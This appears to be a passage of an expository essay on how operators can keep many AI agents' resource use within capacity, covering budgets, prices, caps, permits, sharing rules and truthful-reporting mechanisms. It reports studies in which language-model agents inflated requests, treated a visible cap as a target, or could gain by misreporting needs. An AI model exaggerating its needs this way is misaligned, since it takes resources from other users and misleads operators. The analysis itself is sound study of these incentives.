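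The hard token limit can't have produced this saving. A single run that reached 50,000 tokens would have made the variance about three times what Ye and Tan report, so no run under contract can have got that far. The saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds, a similar limit on calls, the reminders, or some combination of these. The experiment is good evidence that contracts stop pairs of agents from revising endlessly, but it provides little evidence about how well agents work when a token budget is tight.

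### Budgets for agents that create other agents

A limit on one agent does little if the agent can start others with fresh budgets. If agent D, which has 35 units under the uniform rule, creates three sub-agents with the same ceiling, the four together could use 140 units. Ye and Tan therefore require that the budgets an agent hands out total no more than its own.

They suggest dividing the budget equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each part, or according to the sub-agents' requests, with caps to discourage excessive claims. The parent should first set aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15 per cent. For example, agent D could keep 5 units and give each sub-agent 10. If one sub-agent finishes after using 6, it returns the other 4, and agent D then has 9 units for any sub-agent that needs more.

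Ye and Tan tried this with a chain of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. They found no violations in 50 trials, but the rule they checked was that the budgets added up correctly when the agents received them. The agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 was part of this experiment, and its overrun of 16,000 didn't count as a violation. An overrun of that size can still push the total over the limit if the other agents use their full budgets.

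A limit's effect also depends on what the software treats as a single piece of work. In Docker's agent software, a session shares its budget with the sub-agents it delegates work to, while an unrelated session gets its own. The counters are kept only in memory, so even a resumed conversation gets a fresh budget after the server restarts. To limit total use over a month, an operator has to keep a separate count across sessions.

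### What agents request when they can see the cap

Telling agents about a cap may change what they ask for. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested this in an experiment called Resource Commons, in which four language-model agents shared 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw the needs and values of all four tasks and made one request. The system reduced any request above 30 to 30, and if the total still exceeded 100, it shared the capacity in proportion to the reduced requests. The agents could see the number 30 in only some runs.

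Abdullah X counted how often agents that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30. One set of agents was told to maximise their own principal's payoff, and another to maximise the total welfare of all four. Each cell of the table is out of 256 requests.

| Objective | Cap hidden | Cap shown | Cap shown, with instruction to request only what the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own principal's payoff | 0 | 7 | 0 |
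| Total welfare | 2 | 16 | 0 |

Seeing the cap thus led a few agents to treat it as a target. Abdullah X connects this with anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a recently seen number. The effect is statistically clear but small, since the highest count is only about 6 per cent of requests. The measure also misses other exaggeration, such as when an agent needs 12 units and asks for 25. In this setting, adding one sentence to the prompt removed the requests for exactly 30.

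A later analysis, done after the main one, found more surprisingly that GPT-4.1 Mini agents with no cap did worse as a group when their objective was changed from their own principal's payoff to total welfare. Average efficiency fell from 0.997 to 0.825, and requests that had matched needs now far exceeded them. In their written reasoning, some agents justified requesting enough for the wider system's demand on the grounds that they were supposed to serve everyone.

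Proportional sharing wastes resources when one agent requests enough for the whole group. If agent A needs 10 units but requests 130 on the group's behalf, while the others request only what they need, it receives 52 units and can use only 10. A cap limits this waste. With a hidden cap of 30, the GPT-4.1 Mini agents' efficiency was 0.958. Abdullah X presents the finding as a hypothesis for a further study because the original plan didn't include it.

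The experiment comes from a single preprint, and its agents played only one round, so they had no chance to learn from the results. The four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) were mostly small and all well behind the strongest of 2026. The sharing rule kept the total within 100 in every run, whatever the agents asked for, so the experiment can show how well the resource was shared out but can't test whether the limit would hold.

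### The limits that AI providers set

AI companies already limit how much their customers' agents can use, citing both congestion and cost. In the spring of 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the programming assistant Copilot, tightened the limits on its plans for individuals and paused new sign-ups for several of them. It said that agents working in parallel for long periods were using far more computing capacity than the plans were designed to support, and that service would get worse for everyone if it did nothing. The limit per session is meant to prevent overload at peak times. The weekly limit on tokens restrains long parallel jobs, which had become so expensive that a handful of requests could cost GitHub more than the price of the plan.

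Anthropic gave similar reasons when it announced weekly limits in July 2025. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company estimated that the limits would affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers and said that one user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* adds that, according to the company, some subscribers ran Claude in the background around the clock, which reduced capacity for everyone, and others shared accounts or resold access. OpenAI says it limits customers to protect against abuse, keep access fair and control the total load. These are the companies' own explanations, given without capacity figures that an outsider could check.

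Limits on individual customers don't ensure that total demand stays within a provider's capacity. OpenAI's documentation has separate error messages for a customer that exceeds its limits and for an overloaded model, which can happen even when every customer is within its limits. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict how quickly use may grow. Anthropic lets an organisation exceed its recent peak by only a fixed amount each minute, so a customer that starts a thousand agents at once may have requests refused while still below its ordinary limit. If refused agents all retry at once, they can cause a second overload. OpenAI advises developers to add a random delay before each retry, and it counts failed requests against the customer's limit.

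Subscribers may be able to pay to keep using a service after they reach their plan's limit. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that subscribers can then switch to paying by use, up to a monthly spending limit that they may set to "unlimited". Soon after tightening its limits, GitHub (2026) announced that credits and budgets would replace Copilot's allowance of requests, and that it would loosen the limits once customers were paying for what they used.

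## Prices, and what happens when the price is capped

GitHub's plan to loosen Copilot's limits once customers paid for what they used relies on a familiar idea. If people want more of something than there is, the seller can raise the price until they buy less. For a price to keep the total use of many agents within capacity, four things have to be true:

- Agents use less as the price rises, and would use very little if it rose far enough.
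- The price can rise as far as it needs to.
- The operator charges for every unit that agents use.
- Each agent takes the price as given and doesn't change its own demand in order to move it.

When all four conditions hold, some price brings total demand down to capacity, and the operator only has to find it. Perfect meters would let the operator charge for every unit, and very small agents would take the price as given, but the other two conditions could still fail.

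### Finding the market-clearing price

Suppose that agent i demands d<sub>i</sub>(1 − p/10) units at a price of p credits per unit. It demands its full need, d<sub>i</sub>, when the resource is free, half of that at a price of 5, and nothing at 10. Total demand from the four agents is 130 − 13p units, which equals the capacity of 100 when p is 30/13, or about 2.31. At this market-clearing price, agents A to D use 7.7, 15.4, 30.8 and 46.2 units.

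Proportional sharing gave the same amounts, but the two methods agree here only because all four agents react to the price in the same way. Suppose instead that agent D makes promotional videos worth at most 2 credits per unit, so that it wants 60(1 − p/2). The price then settles at about 0.81, and agent D gives up 24 of the 30 missing units while agent A gives up less than one. The operator didn't need to know anything about the videos to get this result. At a market-clearing price, every agent that buys values its last unit at that price, so moving a unit from one agent to another can't raise the total value. But value here means willingness to pay, which also depends on how much money an agent has.

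An operator that doesn't know the demand curve can look for the price by trial and error, raising it when demand exceeds capacity and lowering it when demand falls short. A simple rule changes the price each round by k times the excess demand, where k is the step size. The table starts from a price of zero.

| Round | Price, step 0.05 | Demand | Price, step 0.2 | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
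| 2 | 1.50 | 110.5 | 6 | 52 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 103.7 | 0 | 130 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 101.3 | 6 | 52 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 100.5 | 0 | 130 |

The price approaches 2.31 with the smaller step but swings between 0 and 6 forever with the larger one. The rule would take it from 6 to −3.6, but the operator doesn't pay agents to use the resource, so the price stops at zero. Raising the price by 1 cuts demand by 13, so each round with step size k multiplies the distance from 2.31 by 1 − 13k. That factor is 0.35 for a step of 0.05 and −1.6 for a step of 0.2, and the price settles only if k is below 2/13, or about 0.15. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) describes the same dilemma for central planners, whose adjustments converge too slowly if the steps are too small and not at all if they are too large.

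The swing could escape notice because demand averages 91, so a daily report would show use comfortably below capacity. Even with the smaller step, demand stays above 100 in every round while the price rises to 2.31. An operator that cares about the limit should therefore start with a price that is too high. From a price of 5, the same small step raises demand from 65 to 88 and then 96. Demand never passes 100, though some capacity sits idle.

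A step size that is safe for a few agents can be too large for many. With four copies of each agent and four times the capacity, raising the price by 1 cuts demand by 52, and a step size of 0.05 produces the same price swing between 0 and 6. Basing each price change on excess demand as a fraction of capacity avoids this particular problem.

The operator can skip the trial and error by collecting bids before anyone uses the resource. Lynne Kiesling, an economist who has helped develop such markets for electricity, describes one trial on her blog, Knowledge Problem. Devices in more than a hundred homes on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State took part in a year-long auction. In systems of this kind, thermostats and water heaters submit bids every few minutes, and the market computes a price from them. By Kiesling's account, the trial kept demand within the local power line's limit, which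 varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts, and households that paid the changing price saved 27 per cent on their bills. This is a proponent's summary, but it is evidence from real homes that a price can keep demand within a physical limit. The devices ran software written to respond to the price, but many AI agents are not written to do so.

### Agents that barely react to cost

An agent's instructions usually describe a task, while its principal pays the bill. The two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification incurred a charge for every call, and the growing cost didn't stop them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that charging by the unit is already standard for language models. It also reports that weekly use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in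 December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Nobody set those prices to hold total use to a fixed amount, so the growth isn't a failure of pricing, but it does show that charging per unit doesn't by itself limit total use.

If agent D ignores the price and always takes 60 units, the other three must share the remaining 40. The market-clearing price rises from 2.31 to 4.29, and agents A, B and C get only 57 per cent of what they need. If agent C also ignores the price, C and D together take all 100 units, and the price has to reach 10 before A and B stop using any. If agent B ignores the price as well, the three take 120 units and no price can bring total use within capacity.

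Buyers can have good reasons to ignore today's price. *Pricing in Crisis* (Gerlagh, Liski and Vehviläinen, 2026) studies electricity markets in which some buyers can't adjust because of their equipment, their contracts or their need for what they are buying. These "sticky" buyers decide in advance how much to use, based on the price they expect. When supply is tight, the price therefore reflects only what the flexible buyers are willing to pay. An agent carrying out a plan its principal approved last week is in much the same position as a sticky buyer.

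An operator or principal can make agents more responsive by telling them the current price and how much the task is worth, but this helps only if the agents weigh the two sensibly. Letting the principal react instead is more reliable but slower, since a person who reads a monthly bill can't respond to a shortage that lasts an hour.

A hard budget limits even an agent that ignores the price. At price p, an agent with m credits can buy at most m/p units, so a high enough price forces it to use less. If agent D tries to take 60 units but has only 100 credits, the market clears at about 2.20 and agent D has to stop at 45. If the budgets total M credits, a price of M/C keeps total use within the capacity C, whatever the agents try to buy. For example, four agents with 60 credits each can't buy more than 100 units at a price of 2.4. This limit holds only if the software enforces the budgets and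 no agent receives more credit during the period.

### A ceiling on the price

A price cap and a budget have opposite effects on resource use. A budget limits an agent's total spending, so the agent can buy less when the price rises. A price cap limits how far the price of each unit can rise, which keeps demand higher than it would otherwise have been. The four agents with 60 credits each couldn't exceed capacity at a price of 2.4. If the operator caps the price at 1, each agent can afford 60 units, which covers even the largest need, so the budgets no longer limit anyone's use.

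If the cap is above 2.31, the price can still reach the market-clearing level. At a cap of 1, agents demand 117 units, 17 more than are available, and the price can't rise any further, so the operator needs a sharing rule to remove the excess. The table shows the result under the uniform rule, where the common ceiling is now 37.

| | Use at 2.31 | Demand at the cap of 1 | Uniform rule at the cap |
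|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 7.7 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent B | 15.4 | 18 | 18 |
| Agent C | 30.8 | 36 | 36 |
| Agent D | 46.2 | 54 | 37 |
| Total (rounded) | 100 | 117 | 100 |

Proportional sharing at the cap would return every agent to the amount in the first column, but agents would now have a reason to exaggerate their requests. Agent D gets 46.2 units at 1 credit each and would pay 2.31 for the next one. If it requests 74 units instead of the 54 it wants, it gets exactly 54, while the other three agents' combined share falls from 53.8 units to 46. At an uncapped price of 2.31, agent D already has all the units it wants, and any more would cost more than they are worth to it. An agent that inflates its request under the cap gains the difference between the two prices on the first extra unit it obtains.

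Operators may still have good reasons to cap the price, such as protecting agents with little money. If agent A carries a small clinic's alarms and has 15 credits a day, it can afford only 6.5 units at a price of 2.31, but all 10 at a price of 1. Whether it gets all 10 depends on the sharing rule.

Caps also limit sudden price spikes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets run by AI agents could move faster than people can react. It cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. A cap limits how much an agent can lose on each unit before somebody intervenes. It can also reduce the swings caused by a badly tuned pricing rule. With the step of 0.2, the price swings between 0 and 6 without a cap, and between 1.2 and 3 with a cap of 3. Demand then alternates between 114 and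 91 instead of 130 and 52, but still exceeds capacity in every other round.

The harm a cap does depends largely on how the shortage is distributed. Weitzman points out that the loss can be very large if some people go entirely without, and smaller if everyone gives up a little, and that people also waste time waiting. A binding cap also hides the size of the shortage. The price stays at 1 whether demand exceeds capacity by 17 units or by 70, so the operator can no longer tell from it how much extra capacity would be worth buying.

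How well an operator can ration should influence where it sets the price. *Rationed price controls and "prices versus quantities"* (2022) extends Weitzman's analysis to prices combined with rationing. In one of its examples, where rationing is inefficient, the best fixed price is always above the expected market-clearing price. By that reasoning, an operator with a crude sharing rule would do better to set the price above its best guess of the market-clearing price, accepting some idle capacity in exchange for fewer shortages.

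### When to fix the price and when to fix the quantity

Weitzman asked whether a central authority should set a price or a quantity. The choice matters because the authority has to commit before it knows how much people will want. If it knew everything, either choice would have the same result, just as a price of 2.31 and a limit of 100 units do for the four agents. When demand differs from what the authority expected, the quantity changes if the price is fixed, and the value of an extra unit changes if the quantity is fixed.

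His main model is about production, but a footnote applies it to sharing out a scarce good such as petrol. Translated into those terms, his formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity limit is

Δ = σ²(v − h) / 2v²

Here v is how quickly the value of an extra unit to the agents falls as they use more, and h is how quickly the harm from an extra unit rises. The variance σ² measures the operator's uncertainty about what an extra unit is worth to the agents. A price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when v is larger than h. Greater uncertainty increases the better method's advantage but doesn't change which method is better.

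For the four agents, v is 1/13, or about 0.077. Suppose that on busy days they would pay 1 credit more for any given unit than on an average day, and on quiet days 1 credit less. The two kinds of day are equally common, so σ² is 1. A fixed price of 2.31 leads to use of 113 units on busy days and 87 on quiet ones, while a limit that binds on both kinds of day holds use at 100. If every extra unit does the same harm, the price is better by an average of 6.5 credits a day, because agents use more when the resource is worth more to them. But if each extra unit does 0.5 credits more harm than the one before, the price is worse by about 36 credits a day.

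When exceeding capacity is catastrophic, harm is low up to the hundredth unit and enormous just beyond it. Weitzman's formula is an approximation for smooth curves, but it clearly shows that the case for a fixed price gets worse without limit as h grows. He writes that it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices in emergencies, and gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would find the cheapest ones, but it might attract too few, which would be disastrous.

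An operator that used only a fixed price would have to set it for the busiest days. Keeping use within 100 units on those days requires a price of 3.31, and at that price the agents use only 74 units on quiet days. If an even busier day came, they would still exceed 100 units.

Weitzman adds two considerations that apply well to AI agents. First, prices become more attractive when there are many users whose circumstances vary independently, because a price automatically shifts the resource to those who value it most at the time. This advantage shrinks when the users are alike, and copies of one model doing similar work may all become busy at once. Second, prices become less attractive when demand peaks just as extra use is most dangerous, because a fixed price lets use rise at the worst possible time. For example, a heatwave raises the demand for electricity to cool servers and also lowers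 the load that a power line can safely carry.

### Tradable permits and a safety valve

Weitzman's footnote also contains a better idea for a resource whose supply is known. The authority hands out ration tickets for the whole supply and lets people resell them. If an operator issues 100 tickets for 100 units, it fixes the total directly, and the participants divide the units by trading tickets.

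Suppose each of the four agents receives 25 tickets. If they trade as price-takers, the ticket price settles at 2.31. Agents A and B sell 26.9 tickets between them, agent C buys 5.8 and agent D buys 21.2. Each agent ends up with the number of units it would get under the market-clearing price, but the buyers pay the agents that sell tickets instead of the operator. An agent that ignores the price can still push it up for the others, but it can't push total use above 100 as long as the operator cuts off anyone who runs out of tickets.

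When the number of permits is fixed, unexpectedly high demand can make them extremely expensive. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposes combining permits with charges to control pollution. Firms trade a limited number of permits, pay a set charge for each unit they emit beyond what their permits cover, and receive a smaller payment for each permit they leave unused. No firm will pay more for a permit than the charge, so the charge caps the permit price. The payment for unused permits sets a floor.

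The consultancy Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2018) explains why such a hybrid can do better than either method alone. If cutting pollution proves very costly, a strict limit on permits may force firms to spend more to avoid the last unit of pollution than its damage would cost. The price ceiling lets them pollute a little more instead. Oxera recommends setting the ceiling above the best estimate of the ideal tax, because that estimate is uncertain. However, Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, remark that regulators rarely adopt the elaborate schemes economists have derived for this problem.

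A price ceiling lets total use exceed the target when keeping to it would cost too much. This works for pollution because a firm can always emit another tonne, and one more tonne usually does only a little more damage. Suppose the operator of a server issues 100 permits and sells extra units at 3 credits each. On a normal day, permits trade at 2.31 credits and nobody buys extra units. On a day when the agents need 160 units in total, the market-clearing price would be 3.75 credits, but the ceiling holds it at 3, so the agents buy 12 extra units and total use reaches 112. If the server crashes when use exceeds 100 units, selling those extra units causes the crash that the permits were meant to prevent.

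An operator with a hard limit can keep the price ceiling only if it has spare capacity to sell at that price. It might issue 90 permits and hold back 10 units as a reserve, or rent capacity from another provider. The reserve would be enough on a day with a total need of 140, when agents want 98 units at a price of 3. But it would leave 9 units idle on a normal day, and it would run out on a day with a need of 160. The operator would then have to let the price rise above 3, or refuse 12 units of demand and use a sharing rule to divide what is available.

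### A cap that follows demand

A fixed price cap is crude because the right cap depends on who is buying. Gerlagh and colleagues derive a cap that changes with demand. They start from the premise that an uncapped price works badly when many buyers are sticky, meaning that they barely respond to price. Flexible buyers then give up almost everything, including very valuable uses, so that sticky buyers can keep units they hardly need.

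This happens among the four agents if C and D ignore the price and take all 100 units they need. At the market-clearing price of 10, A and B get nothing. According to the value curves behind the demand formula, C and D pay 1,000 credits for units worth 500 to them, and the last of those units are worth almost nothing. A and B would each have paid nearly 10 credits for their first unit.

Gerlagh and colleagues propose capping the price at the level where buyers' total spending equals the total value they get from what they buy. If demand still exceeds supply at that price, the operator cuts everyone's demand by the same proportion. For the four agents, the cap is about 5.33. Agents A and B then want 14 units between them, and total demand is 114, so each agent receives about 88 per cent of what it asks for. The paper assumes that rationing removes the same proportion of the value as of the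 quantity. On that assumption, total value rises from 500 to 533 credits, so the cap here improves the allocation as well as protecting agents from a high price.

Under this rule, the cap depends only on demand. It falls when sticky buyers make up more of the market and rises when flexible ones do. A sudden loss of capacity changes how much the operator has to ration, but not the cap. The cap is also high enough for price increases to reduce use substantially before any rationing begins. In one version of the model, flexible buyers have to cut their use by at least 63 per cent first.

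Gerlagh and colleagues simulated the rule's effect on France's wholesale electricity market in the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. In their central scenario, it would have cut the expected cost of buying electricity by roughly €200 billion, about two thirds of the total. Rationing would have been more frequent than traders already expected under the European Union's own capping rules, but the total amount rationed would not have been much greater.

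For AI agents, the value curves are hard to know. The paper assumes that the authority sees the whole demand schedule and can work out which part of it is sticky. That is at least plausible for an electricity exchange, which collects bids at many prices, but a provider that only counts tokens at a single posted price sees one point on the curve. Even with perfect information, the price cap relies on proportional rationing to keep total use within the limit, which again gives agents a reason to inflate their requests.

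### Services that depend on one another

The examples so far concern a single resource, but an AI agent often needs several at once, such as a camera feed, a program that extracts features from the images, and a model that interprets them. When different tasks need overlapping combinations of resources, market-clearing prices may not exist.

Suppose speech recognition, translation and search can each serve one agent at a time. One agent needs speech recognition and translation, another needs translation and search, and a third needs search and speech recognition. Each would pay 10 credits for its pair and nothing for half of it. The operator can serve only one agent. If it serves the one that wants speech recognition and translation, search is idle, so its price has to fall to zero. Translation and speech recognition must then cost at least 10 credits each to keep the other two agents away.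 But the agent being served won't pay 20 credits for both. The same contradiction arises whichever agent the operator picks.

Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time AI Service Economy*, worked out when this can happen in networks of AI services. They group the final services by the shared components they rely on. If any two groups are separate or nested, as in a tree, market-clearing prices exist under the paper's assumptions about what agents want. Clearing prices also exist for some overlapping patterns. Outside these patterns, they failed to exist in about 8 per cent of simulated rounds with evenly spread demand.

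The first version of the paper, from March 2026, made the stronger claim that prices settle when dependencies form a tree and swing when they cross. It also reported that a different market design reduced the swings by up to 70 to 75 per cent. In the revised version's simulations, however, how much prices varied depended on how heavily agents used the system, and the shape of the network didn't predict it. At medium load, prices varied more in the tree than in a network with the same capacities and one crossing dependency. The steadier prices under the different design came from a filter that averaged each new price with earlier ones. At the chosen setting, this averaging reduces random variation to about a third of its original size almost by definition.

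Crossing dependencies made it harder to divide the capacity well. In the crossing network under high load, a simple method, which serves the most valuable tasks first, failed to find the best division in 14.7 per cent of rounds, but it always achieved at least 95 per cent of the best possible value. In the tree, it always found the best division.

Lovén and colleagues recommend having an intermediary, which they call an integrator, combine several connected services and sell them as one package. Agents then face a single price and a single capacity, and no longer have to deal with the crossing connections between services. The drawback is that the integrator has to be cautious about how many packages it offers. Under high load, its packages admitted about 20 fewer tasks per round in the tree and 18 fewer in the crossing network, where the ordinary market had admitted more than 90.

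The simulated market could also leave prices below the market-clearing level, as a price cap does, because it stopped after 15 adjustments even if demand still exceeded capacity. When a shortage remained, tasks with the largest reported gain went first, so agents could benefit by overstating how much a task was worth. In the tree, overstating benefited agents in 4 per cent of runs at full capacity and 94 per cent when capacity was a tenth as large.

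The market did not clearly outperform simpler pricing either. Under high load, it achieved 90 to 98 per cent of the researchers' benchmark for value. A posted price that the operator adjusted each round according to demand achieved 91 to 97 per cent, and did better than the market in four of six settings. Under medium load, the market did better in all six.

### Auctions with equal starting budgets

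An operator worried that high prices will let rich principals outbid poor ones can give out equal budgets and let the price rise. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which AI agents start with the same amount of a virtual currency. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a similar auction, in which shipwrecked people divide an island's resources and each has an equal number of clamshells to spend.

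The effect depends on what else the currency can buy. Suppose each of the four agents gets 70 credits a day, which expire at midnight and can buy only this resource. No agent has a reason to save, so each tries to buy everything it needs. At a price of 2, agents A and B buy their 10 and 20 units, and C and D spend all their credits on 35 each. The total is exactly 100, and the division is the same as under the uniform rule because the equal budgets put the same ceiling on every agent. The auction doesn't show which tasks matter most.

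If credits can be saved for another day or spent on other things, an agent with an unimportant task has a reason to hold back and spend more when something urgent comes up. Its spending can then reveal more about how much each task matters. Tomašev and colleagues describe two personal assistants that want to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for payment, and can use the money later for a request that its user cares about more. The drawback for a shared resource is that agents can all spend their saved credits on the same day, so the price must be able to rise that day.

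Equal budgets don't make agents equal in other respects. A principal that receives a budget for each agent can get more by starting another copy, so equal budgets should go to principals rather than to individual agents. Tomašev and colleagues also cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. And if principals can exchange the virtual currency for ordinary money, the richer ones can buy more of it. Tomašev and colleagues think some exchange is unavoidable, since a market with no link to the ordinary economy would be useless. They suggest regulating the exchange, possibly with human oversight.

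## The assumption that agents report their needs truthfully

Several of the sharing rules and a price cap give agents a reason to exaggerate their needs. People face the same temptation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states may have requested more medical supplies than they needed, and that unreliable demand figures made it harder to send supplies where the need was greatest. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) uses this case to introduce the problem of dividing a scarce resource according to the needs that recipients report.

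Under a strategyproof rule, such as the uniform rule, misreporting brings an agent no gain. To define the property exactly, let x<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>−i</sub>) be the amount agent i receives when it requests r<sub>i</sub> and the others request r<sub>−i</sub>, and let u<sub>i</sub> measure how good an amount is for an agent whose true need is d<sub>i</sub>. A rule is strategyproof if

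u<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>(d<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>−i</sub>)) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>−i</sub>))

for every agent, every need and every set of requests. Under such a rule, an agent can simply request what it needs and doesn't have to guess what the others will do.

### Where a false report does harm

An agent that understates its need can push total use over the limit. Suppose the operator grants all requests as long as they total no more than 100 units, and doesn't meter use. Agents C and D need 40 and 60 units but request only 30 and 40. With the other agents' requests, the total is exactly 100, so the operator grants them all, and the agents go on to use 130. Cutting each agent off at the amount granted prevents this, whatever the agents report. Overstated needs still distort the division, because they take units away from agents that could use them.

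| Safeguard | Are honest reports necessary to keep total use within capacity? | Are they necessary to divide the resource well? |
|---|---|---|
| Granting requests that fit, without metering | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing rule, with each agent cut off at its grant | No | Yes |
| Auction, with each agent cut off at what it bought | No | Yes |
| Fixed ceilings on metered use that total at most 100 | No | No, the operator collects no reports |
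| Tradable permits, with a cut-off | No | No, but agents must trade sensibly |

False reports don't affect fixed ceilings, because the ceilings ignore need, but this also makes the allocation worse. Under the sharing rule and the auction, false reports can't push total use over the limit, but they can badly distort how resources are divided among the agents.

### The same lie under four rules

Agent C needs 40 units but requests 80. The other three agents request what they need, which is 10, 20 and 60 units. The table shows the result if the operator stops each agent once it has used its grant.

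| | C's usable share if honest | C's usable share if it requests 80 | Units C receives but can't use | Other agents' total if C is honest | Other agents' total if C requests 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 30.8 | 40 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 52.9 |
| Equal cut | 32.5 | 40 | 20 | 67.5 | 40 |
| Uniform | 35 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Fixed cap of 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Under proportional sharing, requests now total 170 units, so each agent receives 59 per cent of its request. Agent C gets 47.1 units and leaves 7.1 of them idle. It gains 9.2 usable units, and the others lose 16.3. The equal cut does even worse, because the false request raises the apparent shortage from 30 units to 70. The requests of Agents A and B are too small to absorb an equal part of this shortage, so both agents get nothing.

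If agent C had requested 60 units, it would have received exactly 40 under proportional sharing, with no waste. But to work that out, it would have had to know the other agents' requests.

If every agent adjusts its request to the others' requests, proportional sharing can produce the same division that the uniform rule produces from honest requests. Suppose the operator accepts requests of up to 100 units, and each agent keeps changing its request until it either gets exactly what it needs or reaches that maximum. Agents C and D end up requesting 100 units each, agent A about 29 and agent B about 57. Each receives 35 per cent of its request, so A gets 10 units, B gets 20, and C and D get 35 each. But if agent B keeps requesting its true 20 units while the other three adjust, it receives only 8.3.

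Under the uniform rule, agent C requests 40 and receives the common ceiling of 35. Requesting 80 wouldn't raise the ceiling, because C and D would still split whatever A and B leave. Requesting less than 35 would only shift units from C to D. Agent A already receives the amount it needs, so changing its request could only give it too much or too little. No agent can therefore gain by misreporting its needs.

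Agents do worse by exaggerating in a lottery that grants whole requests in random order, at least when their tasks are worthless without the full amount. Agent C, which needs 40 units, wins in seven draws out of twelve if it requests that amount. If it requests 80, it wins in only five, and the extra 40 units are of no use to it.

### One best amount, or always more

Economists call an agent's preferences single-peaked if the agent has one best amount and likes other amounts less the further they are above or below it. Sprumont proved in 1991 that the uniform rule is the only rule that is strategyproof, efficient and anonymous when all agents have such preferences. A rule is efficient if no other division would help one agent without hurting another, and anonymous if shares depend on what agents request and not on who they are.

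An operator who gives up one of these properties can use other rules. Fixed ceilings are strategyproof but leave units idle. Serving agent D first every day, then C, then the others, is strategyproof and efficient but not anonymous. Proportional sharing wastes nothing if agents report truthfully, but it gives them a reason to misreport.

Sprumont's condition requires agents to dislike a surplus. Salamat and colleagues write the benefit of receiving x units as min(x, d) − α·max(x − d, 0), where d is the need and α is the harm that each surplus unit does to the agent. Any α above zero gives the agent a single best amount. But unused computing capacity often does its holder no harm, in which case α is zero. The uniform rule is then still strategyproof in the sense that agents gain nothing by lying, but some agents also lose nothing by it. If agent A carelessly requests 30 units instead of 10,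 it receives 26.7 and leaves 16.7 idle, while C and D each lose 8.3. A small charge for unused units would give agent A a reason to be accurate, if the operator can tell which units went unused.

An agent may also have no best amount. One that searches for a better proof or a cheaper flight can always use more computing power, though each extra unit helps less. If all four agents are like this, each truthfully requests the maximum, and the uniform rule gives them 25 units each. The limit holds, but the operator doesn't learn which agents would benefit most from extra units.

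Asking the agents how much they would gain doesn't help. If an agent always prefers a larger share and its report affects its share, it will make whichever report brings it the most, whatever its true gains are. A strategyproof rule therefore can't let such an agent's report affect its own share. The solution is to make the agent give something up in return for a larger share.

### Charging agents for the harm they do to others

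William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out, between 1961 and 1973, how to set payments that make honesty the best policy. The operator asks every agent how much each outcome is worth to it, picks the outcome with the highest total value, and charges each agent for the loss that its presence causes the others:

p<sub>i</sub> = (the best total the others could reach without agent i) − (the total the others get now)

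Suppose three agents value a single slot on a server at 9, 6 and 4 credits. The operator gives the slot to the agent that values it at 9. Without that agent, the slot would have gone to the one that values it at 6, so the winner pays 6 credits and is 3 credits better off. The other two pay nothing.

The agent that values the slot at 9 wins and pays 6, the highest losing bid. It can't lower this payment by bidding 7, because the payment depends on the other agents' bids. If it bids 5, it loses the slot and its gain of 3. The agent that values the slot at 6 could win by bidding 10, but it would then pay 9, which is 3 more than the slot is worth to it. With two slots, the agents with values of 9 and 6 would win and each pay 4, the highest losing bid.

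The same principle works for a divisible resource. With these payments, the four agents pay 83 credits in total for their 100 units, compared with 231 at the market-clearing price of 2.31. Agent D pays 18.6 credits for 46.2 units, while agent B pays 24.7 for 15.4. Agent D pays less despite taking more because without it there would be no shortage, and the other three would use another 16 units that are worth little to them. Without agent B there would still be a shortage, so the units it takes are worth more to the rest. If agent D's payment depended on its own report, the agent might again gain by understating how much it values the resource.

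Truthful reporting requires real payments. The operator can't simply refund them, because refunds can restore the reason to lie. If the three agents bidding for the slot shared the payment equally, the one with the value of 6 could bid 8.90. It would still lose the slot, but its refund would rise from 2 credits to almost 3. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, accordingly study a setting in which the operator can't redistribute payments. Charging agents in credits they can't use for anything else would avoid the expense, but it would also remove the incentive to report truthfully.

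The computation can also be heavy. Finding the best use of one slot is easy, but choosing among thousands of jobs that need different combinations of resources is a hard packing problem. To set the payments, the operator must solve it again for each winner, with that winner left out. An approximate solution can make lying profitable again. These payments protect against a single agent that lies, but not against agents that coordinate their bids. If the agent with the value of 6 agreed to stay out, the winner would pay only 4.

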